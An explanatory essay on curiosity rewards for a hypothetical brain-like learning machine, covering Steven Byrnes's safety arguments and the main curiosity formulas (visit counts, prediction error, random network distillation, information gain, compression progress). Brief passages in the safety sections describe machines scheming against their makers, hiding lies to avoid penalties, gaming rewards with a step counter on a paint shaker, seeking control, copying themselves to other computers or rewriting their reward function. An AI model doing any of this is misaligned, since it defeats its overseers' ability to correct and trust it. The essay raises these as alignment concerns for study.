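# Curiosity as the main drive of a brain-like learning machine

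## What a brain-like learner is, and why curiosity could be its main drive

In machine learning, a curiosity reward is a score that a program receives for encountering something new, being surprised or learning. Programmers have used such rewards since the early 1990s to make programs explore. The rewards may matter more for a brain-like learner, a machine that does not exist yet. It would learn from scratch using algorithms similar to the brain's, and a built-in rule would score what happens to it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks people could get such a machine to work before they know how to give it sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness. He counts curiosity among the few drives it would probably need. If he is right, the first machine that matches human thinking could be driven mostly by curiosity and a reward for some task.

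### Rewards, values and world models

Brain-like learners belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to reach a goal by trial and error. The program observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Then it observes again, and so on for as long as it runs. The reward function is the fixed rule that turns events into these numbers. The program has to learn to act so that the total comes out as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

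J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes.

A reward function may take up only a line or two of code, yet it largely determines what the program becomes good at. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, AlphaZero gets better at winning as it trains, but with the signs swapped, it gets better at losing.

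Rewards often come late. A chess program gets nothing until the game ends, and the founder of a company may wait ten years for the payout. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described the usual remedy in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The learner keeps a value function, its own learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring, and treats a change in that estimate as news. In symbols, the news after each step is

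δ = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

where V is the value function. Suppose a chess program rates its position at 0.5, takes a piece, and rates the new position at 0.7. No reward has arrived, so r is 0, and with γ set to 1 the difference δ is 0.2. That rise strengthens the tendency to make such captures, and it also nudges up the rating of the earlier position. Over many games the knowledge of what leads to winning spreads backwards from the last move to the first. The method goes by the name of temporal-difference learning.

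A learner that plans also needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the results of the learner's own actions. Sutton stressed to Patel that the world model learns from everything the learner senses, and that reward is only a small part of this. To plan, the learner considers several actions, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, uses the value function to rate the predicted results, and carries out the action with the best rating. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of a health assistant that could recommend either a local gym or a health podcast. It would predict how each suggestion would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and choose on that basis. The reward function scores the actual result only after the action, and that score corrects the value function.

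The order of events matters because the reward function takes no part in the choice itself. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, illustrates this with addictive drugs. Many people know that taking such a drug would trigger a large reward in the brain, but they refuse it because they plan with their value function, which rates the plan "become an addict" badly. Some alcoholics even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. A learner's value function therefore determines what it wants at a given moment. Past rewards have shaped that function, but its ratings can differ from them.

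### Two parts of the brain

Byrnes believes that the human brain runs some version of this scheme, though nobody has yet worked out the details. In a series of essays he revised in 2026 (he describes the changes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*), he divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, learns from scratch and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Genes fix its layout and learning rules, but its outputs are as good as random early in life and become useful only through experience. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and the reward function that trains the larger part. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex may run much the same learning algorithm. On Byrnes's admittedly simplified account, the two animals come to lead different lives because the human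 brainstem sends rewards for social standing and the squirrel's sends rewards for burying nuts.

The innate part has no direct access to what the learning part has learned. For example, a mouse innately runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Evolution could not have wired this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and no gene can specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent birds. So the innate part has its own crude visual system. The same limit separates innate drives from goals. An innate drive, such as hunger, is a component of the reward function. The hypothalamus has no circuit that represents debt, so the goal of getting out of debt forms later, in the learning part, from years of rewards and many learned concepts.

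All this is a hypothesis. A scientist who finds it persuasive wrote in the magazine Asterisk that it is "far from validated in its details", but cited some evidence for it. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex a fairly uniform learning machine. Most evolutionary psychologists, who think the cortex comes with specialised modules, disagree with Byrnes, as do those who liken evolution to a first round of training. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) state flatly in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no animal starts from a randomly initialised network.

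Byrnes could still be right about machines even if he is wrong about the brain's anatomy, because an engineer can join a blank learning system to a small fixed reward function whether or not the brain has that form. But if animals depend on a lot of inherited knowledge, a truly blank machine may need more help at the start than Byrnes supposes.

### What would go into the innate part

Anyone who builds a brain-like learner has to decide what to put in its reward function. Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients into three groups. The first contains drives that are necessary for general intelligence. Curiosity is his main example, though he puts a question mark after it, and he adds a possible drive to attend to people and their speech. The second contains all the other human drives, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, the fear of spiders, and the social drives, which are the innate drives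 behind sympathy, guilt, fairness and the wish for approval. The third contains anything else a programmer invents, including drives no animal has ever had. For example, a company might reward its machine for a rising bank balance or a better solar cell.

Byrnes leaves social drives out of the necessary set because they vary widely among intelligent people, so intelligence probably does not depend on them. Some sociopaths understand science, language and other people very well and carry out elaborate plans, and we would readily call a machine with those abilities intelligent. Autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a much-studied patient known as SM, who has no working amygdala and hardly any negative social emotions, also have general intelligence, though social drives differ widely between these groups.

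These cases support a little less than Byrnes concludes from them. They show that intelligence survives large changes in the social drives, but not that a mind could reach adult ability with no social drives from the start. Each of these people grew up among others who talked to them, taught them and looked after them, and Byrnes thinks that sociopaths have some social drives, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. Dupoux and colleagues point out how much children learn by imitation and instruction, and how early infants turn towards faces and voices. But turning towards a face is much simpler than caring about the person, and a machine could do the first without the second.

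Byrnes gives two kinds of reason for counting curiosity as necessary. The first comes from experience. People seem to have the drive innately, and programs have needed something like it to do well at certain games, the best known being Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. The second is a problem that every learner faces if it starts out knowing nothing.

### The starting problem

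A beginner has no idea which actions lead to reward, so at first it can only act at random. If a robot earns its first reward only after twenty correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a random run succeeds about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts. Until then, the robot learns nothing about what to pursue. If its value function starts at zero everywhere and every reward is zero, then δ = 0 + γ·0 − 0 = 0 at each step, and the estimates never change. A world model does not solve this problem. The robot may learn to predict perfectly what its actions do, but it will still give every plan it can imagine the same rating. Byrnes makes the same point about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a world model of the games it plays, saying that it would produce random actions forever if its reward function always returned zero.

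A curiosity reward breaks the deadlock because nearly everything is new to a beginner. The robot receives rewards from the first minute, its value function starts to assign different values to different situations, and it moves on from familiar places to new ones. Eventually it finds the task reward, the reward for the outcome its designer wanted, and by then it has also learned to navigate its surroundings. A more experienced machine might seek information simply because it had learned that information is useful, and Byrnes thinks the builders could probably switch off the innate drive at that stage.

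There are at least two other ways to solve the starting problem, and both weaken the claim that curiosity is indispensable. Designers can choose a task reward that comes often. Silver and Sutton note that the world has many measurable quantities, such as cost, exam results and energy use, and a machine that gets a new reading every minute does not have to wait for a rare success. Designers can also let the machine begin with human knowledge. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, first trained on about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through its own attempts. However, frequent rewards mainly teach what is relevant to the quantity being measured, and a machine that starts with human data is not learning from scratch. Curiosity therefore remains the obvious choice for a machine that must start with no knowledge and learn about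 nearly everything.

### Why the social drives might be missing

Curiosity is also simple to program. A learner with a world model constantly makes predictions and immediately finds out how wrong they were, and a programmer can turn that error into a reward with a short formula. The formula doesn't refer to people, objects or anything else in the world. Both machine learning and psychology have a large literature on curiosity. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might get a sufficient innate part working after a couple of tries, though he says it could be very hard.

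Sympathy is difficult from the first step, because the reward function would have to respond to another person's pain, and the machine's idea of that pain is a learned pattern somewhere in an enormous, unlabeled world model. The essay in Asterisk describes a scientist who blunders in front of a colleague he admires and feels ashamed. Some innate circuit must have produced the bad feeling, even though none contains the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that the brain has circuits that learn to predict the innate part's reactions from patterns of thought, which ties new concepts to old instincts. He has worked on the question for years and says he does not have the answer.

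Cruder substitutes are limited because a reward function can only respond to what it detects. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying. In a working machine, this is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one, because a lie that nobody catches triggers no penalty.

Byrnes speaks of a default because social drives would end up in a machine only if somebody discovered how they work and then persuaded the builders to include them. Builders would add curiosity without being persuaded, since a machine without it would fail and they would notice. If each team added only what it needed to get results, it would build an unsympathetic machine without ever deciding to. Byrnes also expects builders to routinely add rewards of their own design, such as for making money or inventions, so he does not predict a machine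 driven by curiosity alone. Curiosity would be the main drive where those task rewards are rare, or where the builders mainly want a machine that learns.

### Two other plans for the innate part

Yann LeCun, long the chief AI scientist at Meta, published a design for such a learner in 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It has six modules, including a world model and a module that computes costs, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and the machine tries to keep it low. One part of the cost module, the "intrinsic cost", is permanently fixed to prevent the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs, as a value function does. LeCun suggests that the fixed part might favour a full battery, new situations, the company and praise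 of humans, and signs of joy in people nearby, the last "to motivate empathy", so curiosity and social drives would both be present from the start.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replied that nobody knows what code would produce empathy. He added that the obvious attempt, a network trained on video frames that people have rated for joy, praise and pain, might give its highest rating to a scene of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip and thanking the machine. Hunger, pain and curiosity would each give the machine a reason to want control over its own situation, so several of the design's drives would work against human control, and none would reliably counteract them.

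Silver and Sutton's chapter, by contrast, proposes rewards "grounded" in measured events rather than in an expert's opinion of what the machine did, because a machine that learns from such opinions cannot find strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. To keep the machine useful, they would let the user influence the reward. A neural network would take in the machine's interactions with the user and the world and output the reward as a single number. If the user asked to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, and the user's reported satisfaction would continue to adjust the network. The scheme does not include sympathy itself, and the user's approval is supposed to make up for its absence.

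Byrnes answers that a machine with such a reward can earn more of it by forcing its user to exercise endlessly, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Feedback corrects the value function only after the machine has carried out a plan, which is too late if the machine has copied itself to another computer or rewritten the reward function.

### Who is building such learners

Most of today's AI learns differently. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first by predicting human text, and many researchers expect that approach to be enough. The essay in Asterisk concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety. But investors are now putting a lot of money into the alternative. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, runs a London company called Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence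 adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence by the methods that worked for games. The company calls its planned systems "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, promise in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* a system that will find out everything through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs. It would have no pre-training, so it would face the starting problem in full.

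Sutton also has a company, Oak Lab, which he co-founded with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he left Keen, the AI firm of the game programmer John Carmack, in July 2026 to build a machine that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton and Javed said in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that they want agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people.

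These builders have said little about reward functions beyond the plan in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* and Sutton's answer when Patel asked him what the reward of a general learner should be. Sutton, who is now trying to build such a learner, said the reward function "is arbitrary": winning for a chess program, perhaps nuts for a squirrel, and pleasure and the absence of pain for animals in general. He added that part of it should depend on the learner's growing understanding of its environment, which is a curiosity reward. He mentioned no social drive. Byrnes complains that the whole field gives reward functions too little attention. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

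In LeCun's newer and more detailed blueprint, a 2026 paper with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik, a fixed controller would decide when the machine explores, plans or acts. It would respond to prediction error, novelty, bodily signals such as energy level and pain, and social cues such as a direct gaze. Programmers would write a fitness test and a set of simulated environments, then run something like evolution over millions of simulated lifetimes to find the starting state and the controller, rather than writing most of it by hand. The resulting drives would depend on what the test rewarded, so Byrnes's default would not carry over unchanged. Dupoux and colleagues warn that machines could develop addiction or self-harm, as animals sometimes do when they pursue stand-ins for reproductive success, such as play and exploration. They think broad learners of this kind are probably decades away.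 Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years, with little confidence.

Nobody can run an experiment to find out what a brain-like learner would do, or come to want, if curiosity were its main drive and it had no social drives. The nearest substitutes all differ from it in important ways. Mathematicians have proved theorems about ideal curious agents, but those agents have unlimited computing power. Real programs with curiosity rewards mostly run in video games and simulations, and have nothing like a person's ability to plan. Infants and animals have brains and are curious, but they also feel hunger and fear, and infants are strongly attached to other people. We therefore have to rely on arguments about how a learner turns rewards into wants, and the researchers who know these systems best disagree about that.

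## How curiosity rewards are calculated

Programmers have invented dozens of curiosity rewards, and nearly all of them enter the learner in the same way. At each step the software computes a number i from some record of what the learner has already met or can already predict. It then adds i to the task reward e, if there is one:

r = e + i

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the same learning machinery works for both external and intrinsic rewards, so making a machine curious only requires choosing a formula for the curiosity reward, i. The formulas differ in what they measure as a sign that there is something left to learn.

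### Counting visits

The simplest sign is that the learner has seldom been in a place before. A count-based bonus is

i = β/√N

where N is the number of visits, including the present one, and β sets the strength of the bonus. With β = 1, a place pays 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics. As Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, uncertainty about a place shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly tracks how wrong the learner could still be. A bonus that fades faster has a cost. They cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus no larger than β/N, which would pay only 0.01 on the hundredth visit, cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the learner stops exploring too soon.

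Counting works in a small maze, where the learner keeps returning to the same squares, but it fails almost everywhere else. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, give the example of a simulated walking robot whose situation and action take 26 numbers to describe. Even if a programmer divides the range of each number into only ten parts, the table of counts needs 10²⁶ entries. The robot would hardly ever see the same entry twice, so nearly every situation would count as new.

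Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They use a density model, a program that estimates how probable any given image is in the light of the images so far. The learner asks the model for the probability ρ of the present image, lets the model learn from that image once, and asks again. The new answer, ρ′, is usually higher. If the image were an item in an ordinary tally, with N̂ sightings among n̂ images, the two answers would be

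ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

and solving these equations for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 2 percent to 4 percent, N̂ is 0.96, as if the learner had seen such an image about once before. If it rises only to 2.1 percent, N̂ is about 20, because one more example changed the model very little. With β = 1, the bonus 1/√N̂ is about 1.02 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

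Bellemare and colleagues tested the measure on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew along with the real count. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, where the chicken had spent far more time. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than the true counts, but the bonus only has to be larger for new situations than for familiar ones.

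What counts as familiar now depends on the density model. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) make this objection in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, and add that a learner rewarded for rare situations ends up visiting everything equally often, at which point its learning stagnates. A count also doesn't measure understanding, since a learner can pass a locked box a hundred times without finding out what is in it.

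### Prediction error

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber based the reward directly on prediction error, or how badly the learner had just predicted what it would sense. Suppose it works on a puzzle four times and its prediction errors are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Its rewards are the same numbers, which add up to 1.5. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber says that this early design "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor with a high error would go on to improve. The predictor does improve on the puzzle, but when the outcome is random, its error stays high and so does the reward.

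The designer also has to decide what the learner should predict. The next camera image is a poor choice, though an obvious one. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe a learner that watches leaves moving in a breeze. It cannot predict where each leaf will appear in the image, so it keeps receiving curiosity rewards for watching the leaves, although they have no bearing on anything it does.

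Their remedy is to predict a summary of the image that leaves out such details. One network, the encoder, turns each image s into a short list of numbers φ(s). A second network receives the lists from before and after an action and has to guess which action the learner took. Its mistakes train the encoder, which therefore learns to keep whatever reveals the learner's own actions. A third network, the forward model, takes the earlier list and the action, and predicts the later list. The reward is

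i = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next image, φ̂(s′) is the prediction of its list, and η sets the strength. The double bars with the 2 mean the sum of the squared differences. If the forward model predicts (3, 1) and the actual list is (1, 1), the sum is 4, and with η = 1 the reward is 2.

The encoder drops the leaves because they don't help identify the learner's action. Pathak and colleagues want its summary to keep anything that could affect the learner, such as a car driven by someone else. But a passing car may not help identify the learner's action either, and then nothing in the training forces the encoder to keep it.

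A learner with a good world model may not need the extra encoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 rewards of this type in the same learner. The simplest one, the error in predicting the world model's own internal summary, did better on average than the method of Pathak and colleagues. This fits Byrnes's view that curiosity needs only a short formula once the learner has a world model.

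### Random network distillation

A learner can also measure novelty without predicting the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks that both look at the present image x. The target network receives random weights at the start and never changes, so it turns each image into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers f(x). The predictor network learns to produce the same list, and it practises only on images that the learner meets. The reward is the remaining difference:

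i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers in f(x) have no meaning. They are useful because the predictor matches them well for familiar images and badly for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new examples of that digit. The error was smaller when the training set had included more examples of the digit.

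"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons a prediction can fail: too little training on similar cases, randomness in the outcome, missing information or too simple a model, and training that does not find the best solution. Only too little training on similar cases is a good sign of novelty. The method avoids errors from randomness, missing information and too simple a model because the predictor's target is a fixed calculation on the current image, and the predictor can be the same type of network as the one that produces the target. Imperfect training can still add to the error.

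In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target network exactly on every possible image, and the reward would then vanish even for new things. Burda and colleagues did not see this in the digit test, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the gradual disappearance of the signal as one of the method's serious drawbacks. This would matter more for a machine that has to stay curious for years than for a program that plays one game. Some designs add a shorter memory. Never Give Up, one of the rewards that Keller and colleagues compared, multiplies the error from random network distillation by a measure of how much the current situation differs from recent ones.

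### Information gain and disagreement

All the rewards so far use indirect signs of learning. Information gain measures the change in the learner's beliefs. Suppose a learner finds a switch and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it always turns on a lamp and a 50 percent chance that it does nothing. It presses the switch, the lamp lights up, and its belief that the switch works goes to 100 percent. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

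D(new‖old) = Σ new · log₂(new/old)

The sum runs over the possible explanations. In this example, it equals 1 · log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, because the ruled-out explanation adds nothing. A second press changes no beliefs, so its reward is 0.

If the learner had already been 90 percent sure that the switch worked, a lit lamp would give a reward of only 0.15 bits, and a dark one would give 3.32 bits. The expected gain, weighted by how likely each outcome seems to the learner, is 0.9 · 0.15 + 0.1 · 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A learner that plans can use this figure before it touches the switch.

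The reward is easy to calculate exactly for two explanations, but for a neural network with thousands of weights, the calculation would have to cover every possible setting of the weights, which no computer can do. Houthooft and colleagues approximate it with a network that stores each weight as a best guess plus a margin of uncertainty. The reward is the divergence between these estimates after and before an observation, multiplied by a scaling factor η.

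A substitute that takes less computation uses several models. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) train five prediction models that start from different random weights and learn from different samples of the learner's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions. If the five models predict that a ball will stop after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres, the average is 6 and the variance is 8. After enough throws, the models all predict nearly the same distance and the reward falls to almost zero.

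This calculation doesn't use the actual result of the throw, so the learner can work out the reward for an action it has only imagined. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) built a program around this fact in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. They note that a learner rewarded for errors it has already made tends to return to places that are no longer new. Their program trains its exploring behaviour entirely inside its world model, where it looks for situations in which the models' predictions are likely to differ. A brain-like learner also plans with a world model, so it could pursue discoveries in the same way, before experiencing them.

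Sekar and colleagues also show why disagreement can replace information gain. The expected gain equals the learner's total uncertainty about what comes next, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the correct model. If all the models use the same fixed noise level, the second term is constant, so only the spread of their predictions changes the expected gain. The approximation also requires the five models to differ enough to represent everything the learner might believe.

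Information gain is also mathematically related to counting. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for density models that always raise the probability of what they have just seen, the information gain from an image is at most 1/√N̂. They conclude that a learner with a count-based bonus explores at least as much as one rewarded for information gain.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber changed his own design in 1991. Instead of paying for the size of the error, he paid for the improvement:

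i = error before learning − error after learning

Under learning progress, the puzzle whose errors run 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gives rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, the difference between the first error and the last. However long the learner continues, its total reward from this puzzle can never exceed 0.8. Another puzzle whose error stayed at 0.8 for fifty attempts would give a reward of 0.8 each time under a prediction-error reward, and nothing under learning progress.

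Researchers often measure the improvement in probabilities instead. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) defines the reward as the logarithm of the probability the updated model gives an event, minus the logarithm of the probability the old model gave it. If learning raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 1 bit.

It is hard to measure how much a learner has improved without testing it repeatedly. In Schmidhuber's 1991 program, a second network learned to predict how much the first would change, and the predicted change served as the reward. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's 2007 method instead tracks how the prediction error changes within separate regions of what a robot senses and does, according to *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026). If the errors were falling quickly for grasping but had levelled off for turning the head, the robot would get more reward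 for practising its grasp.

These measurements took so much computation that Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no feasible way of measuring learning progress existed. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) now reports a working method that uses a pair of networks to monitor progress. Another problem is that a network's error sometimes stays flat, or even rises, while the network reorganises itself before a breakthrough. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* notes that this would register as a halt or reversal in learning under a learning-progress reward. The learner may then give up on a hard subject just before it begins to understand it. The paper proposes measuring changes in the network's weights instead.

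### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later extended the idea from single predictions to everything the learner has ever experienced. A regularity in the data lets a computer store them in fewer bits, so an improvement in understanding shows up as a saving in storage:

i = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C is the number of bits needed to store the learner's history using the given model. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also count the size of the model, so the learner cannot gain by storing its whole history inside the model. Suppose a learner's record of the tides takes 10,000 bits, and the learner then discovers that the tides follow the moon. The rule takes 500 bits to write down and the remaining irregularities take 4,000, so the reward for the discovery is 10,000 − 4,500 = 5,500.

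Both models have to work on the same history, which includes events from long ago. In Schmidhuber's design, the search for a better model runs alongside the learner's actions and may take many steps, perhaps during something like sleep. The learner can therefore earn a reward for making sense of an old experience, without seeing anything new. The reward may come long after the actions that led to it, which makes learning harder.

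Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains much of human art, music and humour. In his view, we enjoy a new song while we are still learning its patterns and find it dull once we know it by heart. He admits that the evidence is anecdotal and suggests experiments to test the idea.

In a 2026 position paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that information gain, learning progress and compression progress all measure what a learner has gained after it has done the work. A machine that chooses its own problems needs to estimate beforehand which ones are worth working on. They therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress, and ask whether past progress can predict it.

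Their mathematical answer is that it can, if the progress is recent. They treat experience as a string of bits and look at how its best description shortens as more complex models become available. The stagnation length L is how much the complexity has grown since the last real breakthrough, measured in bits. Under two standard assumptions about which strings are likely to occur, the chance of another breakthrough is roughly

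2⁻ᴸ

Ten more bits of stagnation cut the chance of further progress about a thousandfold. The size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matters, whereas many existing methods rely on the size of the latest improvement. Under a third assumption, which favours strings that a computer can produce quickly, further progress is almost impossible.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber found the same trends in simulations on three very simple kinds of computer. But the formula leaves out a correction that can be large, and converting complexity into running time involves a function that grows faster than any function a program can calculate. The theory also doesn't account for what a problem is about. A learner that knows some physics might have good reason to keep working on a physics problem after years without results.

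### What sets these rewards apart

An ordinary reward function depends on what happens, so two chess programs that win identical games both get +1, regardless of what each has learned. With a curiosity reward, two learners can do the same thing in the same room and receive different rewards. If β = 1, a learner on its first visit gets 1, and one on its hundredth gets 0.1.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the learner's visible actions and the state of the world. In his glossary, *Reward Function Design*, he says that almost all rewards in the technical literature are behaviorist and gives curiosity as one of the rare exceptions. To calculate a prediction error, the software has to read the learner's internal prediction. Plain visit counts are a borderline case, since an outsider with a full log of the learner's movements could compute them.

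Byrnes thinks that human social drives are also non-behaviorist, and that behaviorist rewards eventually produce machines that scheme against their makers. But a reward can depend on what happens inside the learner without involving anything to do with people. A prediction-error reward depends only on the size of the mistake, while on Byrnes's account a social drive has to detect what a thought is about. So although curiosity and sympathy are both non-behaviorist, that doesn't make a curious machine any more sympathetic.

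The other difference is that curiosity rewards normally fade. Food is also less rewarding after a meal, but hunger comes back, whereas a solved puzzle stays solved unless the learner forgets the answer. The value function estimates future reward from past reward, so it soon overestimates the curiosity reward available in a place the learner has already explored. Schmidhuber says that a good learner would have to anticipate the decline. Burda and colleagues estimate the value of the task reward and the curiosity reward separately, partly because the curiosity reward keeps shifting. They also divide the curiosity reward by a running estimate of how much the learner's total curiosity reward varies. This keeps the rewards on a similar scale, so the same settings can work in different games.

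Empowerment is a reward for control that researchers often group with curiosity. Keller and colleagues describe it as high when a learner's actions can bring about many distinguishable outcomes. Even a learner that already understood its surroundings perfectly could keep earning it, as long as many outcomes remained within its reach. A designer could add empowerment to reward control directly, though it is not a curiosity reward in the sense used here.

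### Surprise and the dark room

In the program that Pathak and colleagues described in 2017, the curiosity reward is the forward model's prediction error. Training adjusts the forward model to make this error small, while the part that chooses actions learns to make it large. These aims are compatible because learning to predict events doesn't make a learner seek predictable ones, just as a weather program that gets better at forecasting storms doesn't start to prefer calm weather. The learner goes where it predicts badly, learns to predict what happens there, and moves on.

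A wish to avoid surprise, by contrast, would guide the choice of actions. Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, seems to attribute this wish to every living thing. It holds that perception and action both serve to keep surprise low, where the surprise of an observation is −log p and p is the probability that the creature's model assigned to it. The standard objection, known as the dark room problem, is that a creature in a dark, silent room can predict everything it will sense with a probability of nearly 1, so its surprise is close to zero. If it wanted only to avoid surprise, it should go into such a room and stay there until it starved, which animals do not do.

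Defenders of active inference have two answers. One is that the probabilities include what the creature is built to expect, such as being warm and fed. For an animal with those expectations, hunger in a dark room is very surprising. The other is that a creature choosing between plans cannot yet know what it will observe, so it has to consider what each plan might teach it. The theory rates a plan roughly as

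expected information gain + expected fit with preferred observations

The dark room scores zero on the first term, and it scores badly on the second once the creature is hungry. A room with an untested switch offers 1 bit of expected information, so the creature has a reason to leave the dark room.

This reply makes active inference much more like the other designs. The first term is the information gain described above, and the second acts much like a task reward or an innate drive. Critics can fairly say that if an animal acts to fulfil an expectation of being fed, that expectation is a drive. Schmidhuber's learner would also leave the dark room, for a simpler reason. Once it can predict the darkness perfectly, it can make no further progress, so it gets no reward for staying.

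## What mathematics proves about ideal curious agents

Every program described so far takes shortcuts, such as using five models to represent everything the learner might believe. A mathematician can instead imagine an agent with unlimited computing power, give it an exactly defined goal of pure learning, and prove what it will do. But each proof depends on at least one assumption that would not hold for a brain-like learner.

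### Replacing reward with knowledge

Most of this work builds on AIXI, an ideal reward-seeking agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined around 2000. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes in the agent's actions and returns its observations. It starts with every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth, so simple worlds count for more. Each observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the programs that remain.

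AIXI may stop exploring while much of its world is still unknown, and it can settle for behaviour worse than the best available. In response, Laurent Orseau designed the first knowledge-seeking agent, an idealised agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment. Orseau explains in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) that this agent does not need a teacher to give it rewards. Aslanides adds in *AIXIjs* (2017) that rewards are arbitrary, whereas knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has chosen the candidate worlds and their starting weights. Leike points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a knowledge-seeking agent also never has to choose between exploring and collecting reward, because it only explores.

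### Two measures of knowledge

Orseau's early agents maximise entropy, which is the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the agent assigns to each possible series of observations, and the sum runs over all of them. This is a sensible goal if the world contains no randomness. Several outcomes then seem possible only when the remaining programs disagree, so any outcome will eliminate some of them.

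In a random world, an outcome can be unpredictable even to an agent that knows the true program. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore defines an agent that maximises expected information gain instead of entropy, which excludes this remaining uncertainty. The two measures agree when the world isn't random, but they differ for a coin of unknown bias. If the agent initially considers every bias between 0 and 100 percent heads equally likely, the first toss has an entropy of 1 bit and an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next toss still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the expected gain has dropped to 0.007 bits. An entropy-seeking agent therefore has as much reason as before to toss the coin, while an information-seeking agent will leave it for almost anything it doesn't yet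 understand.

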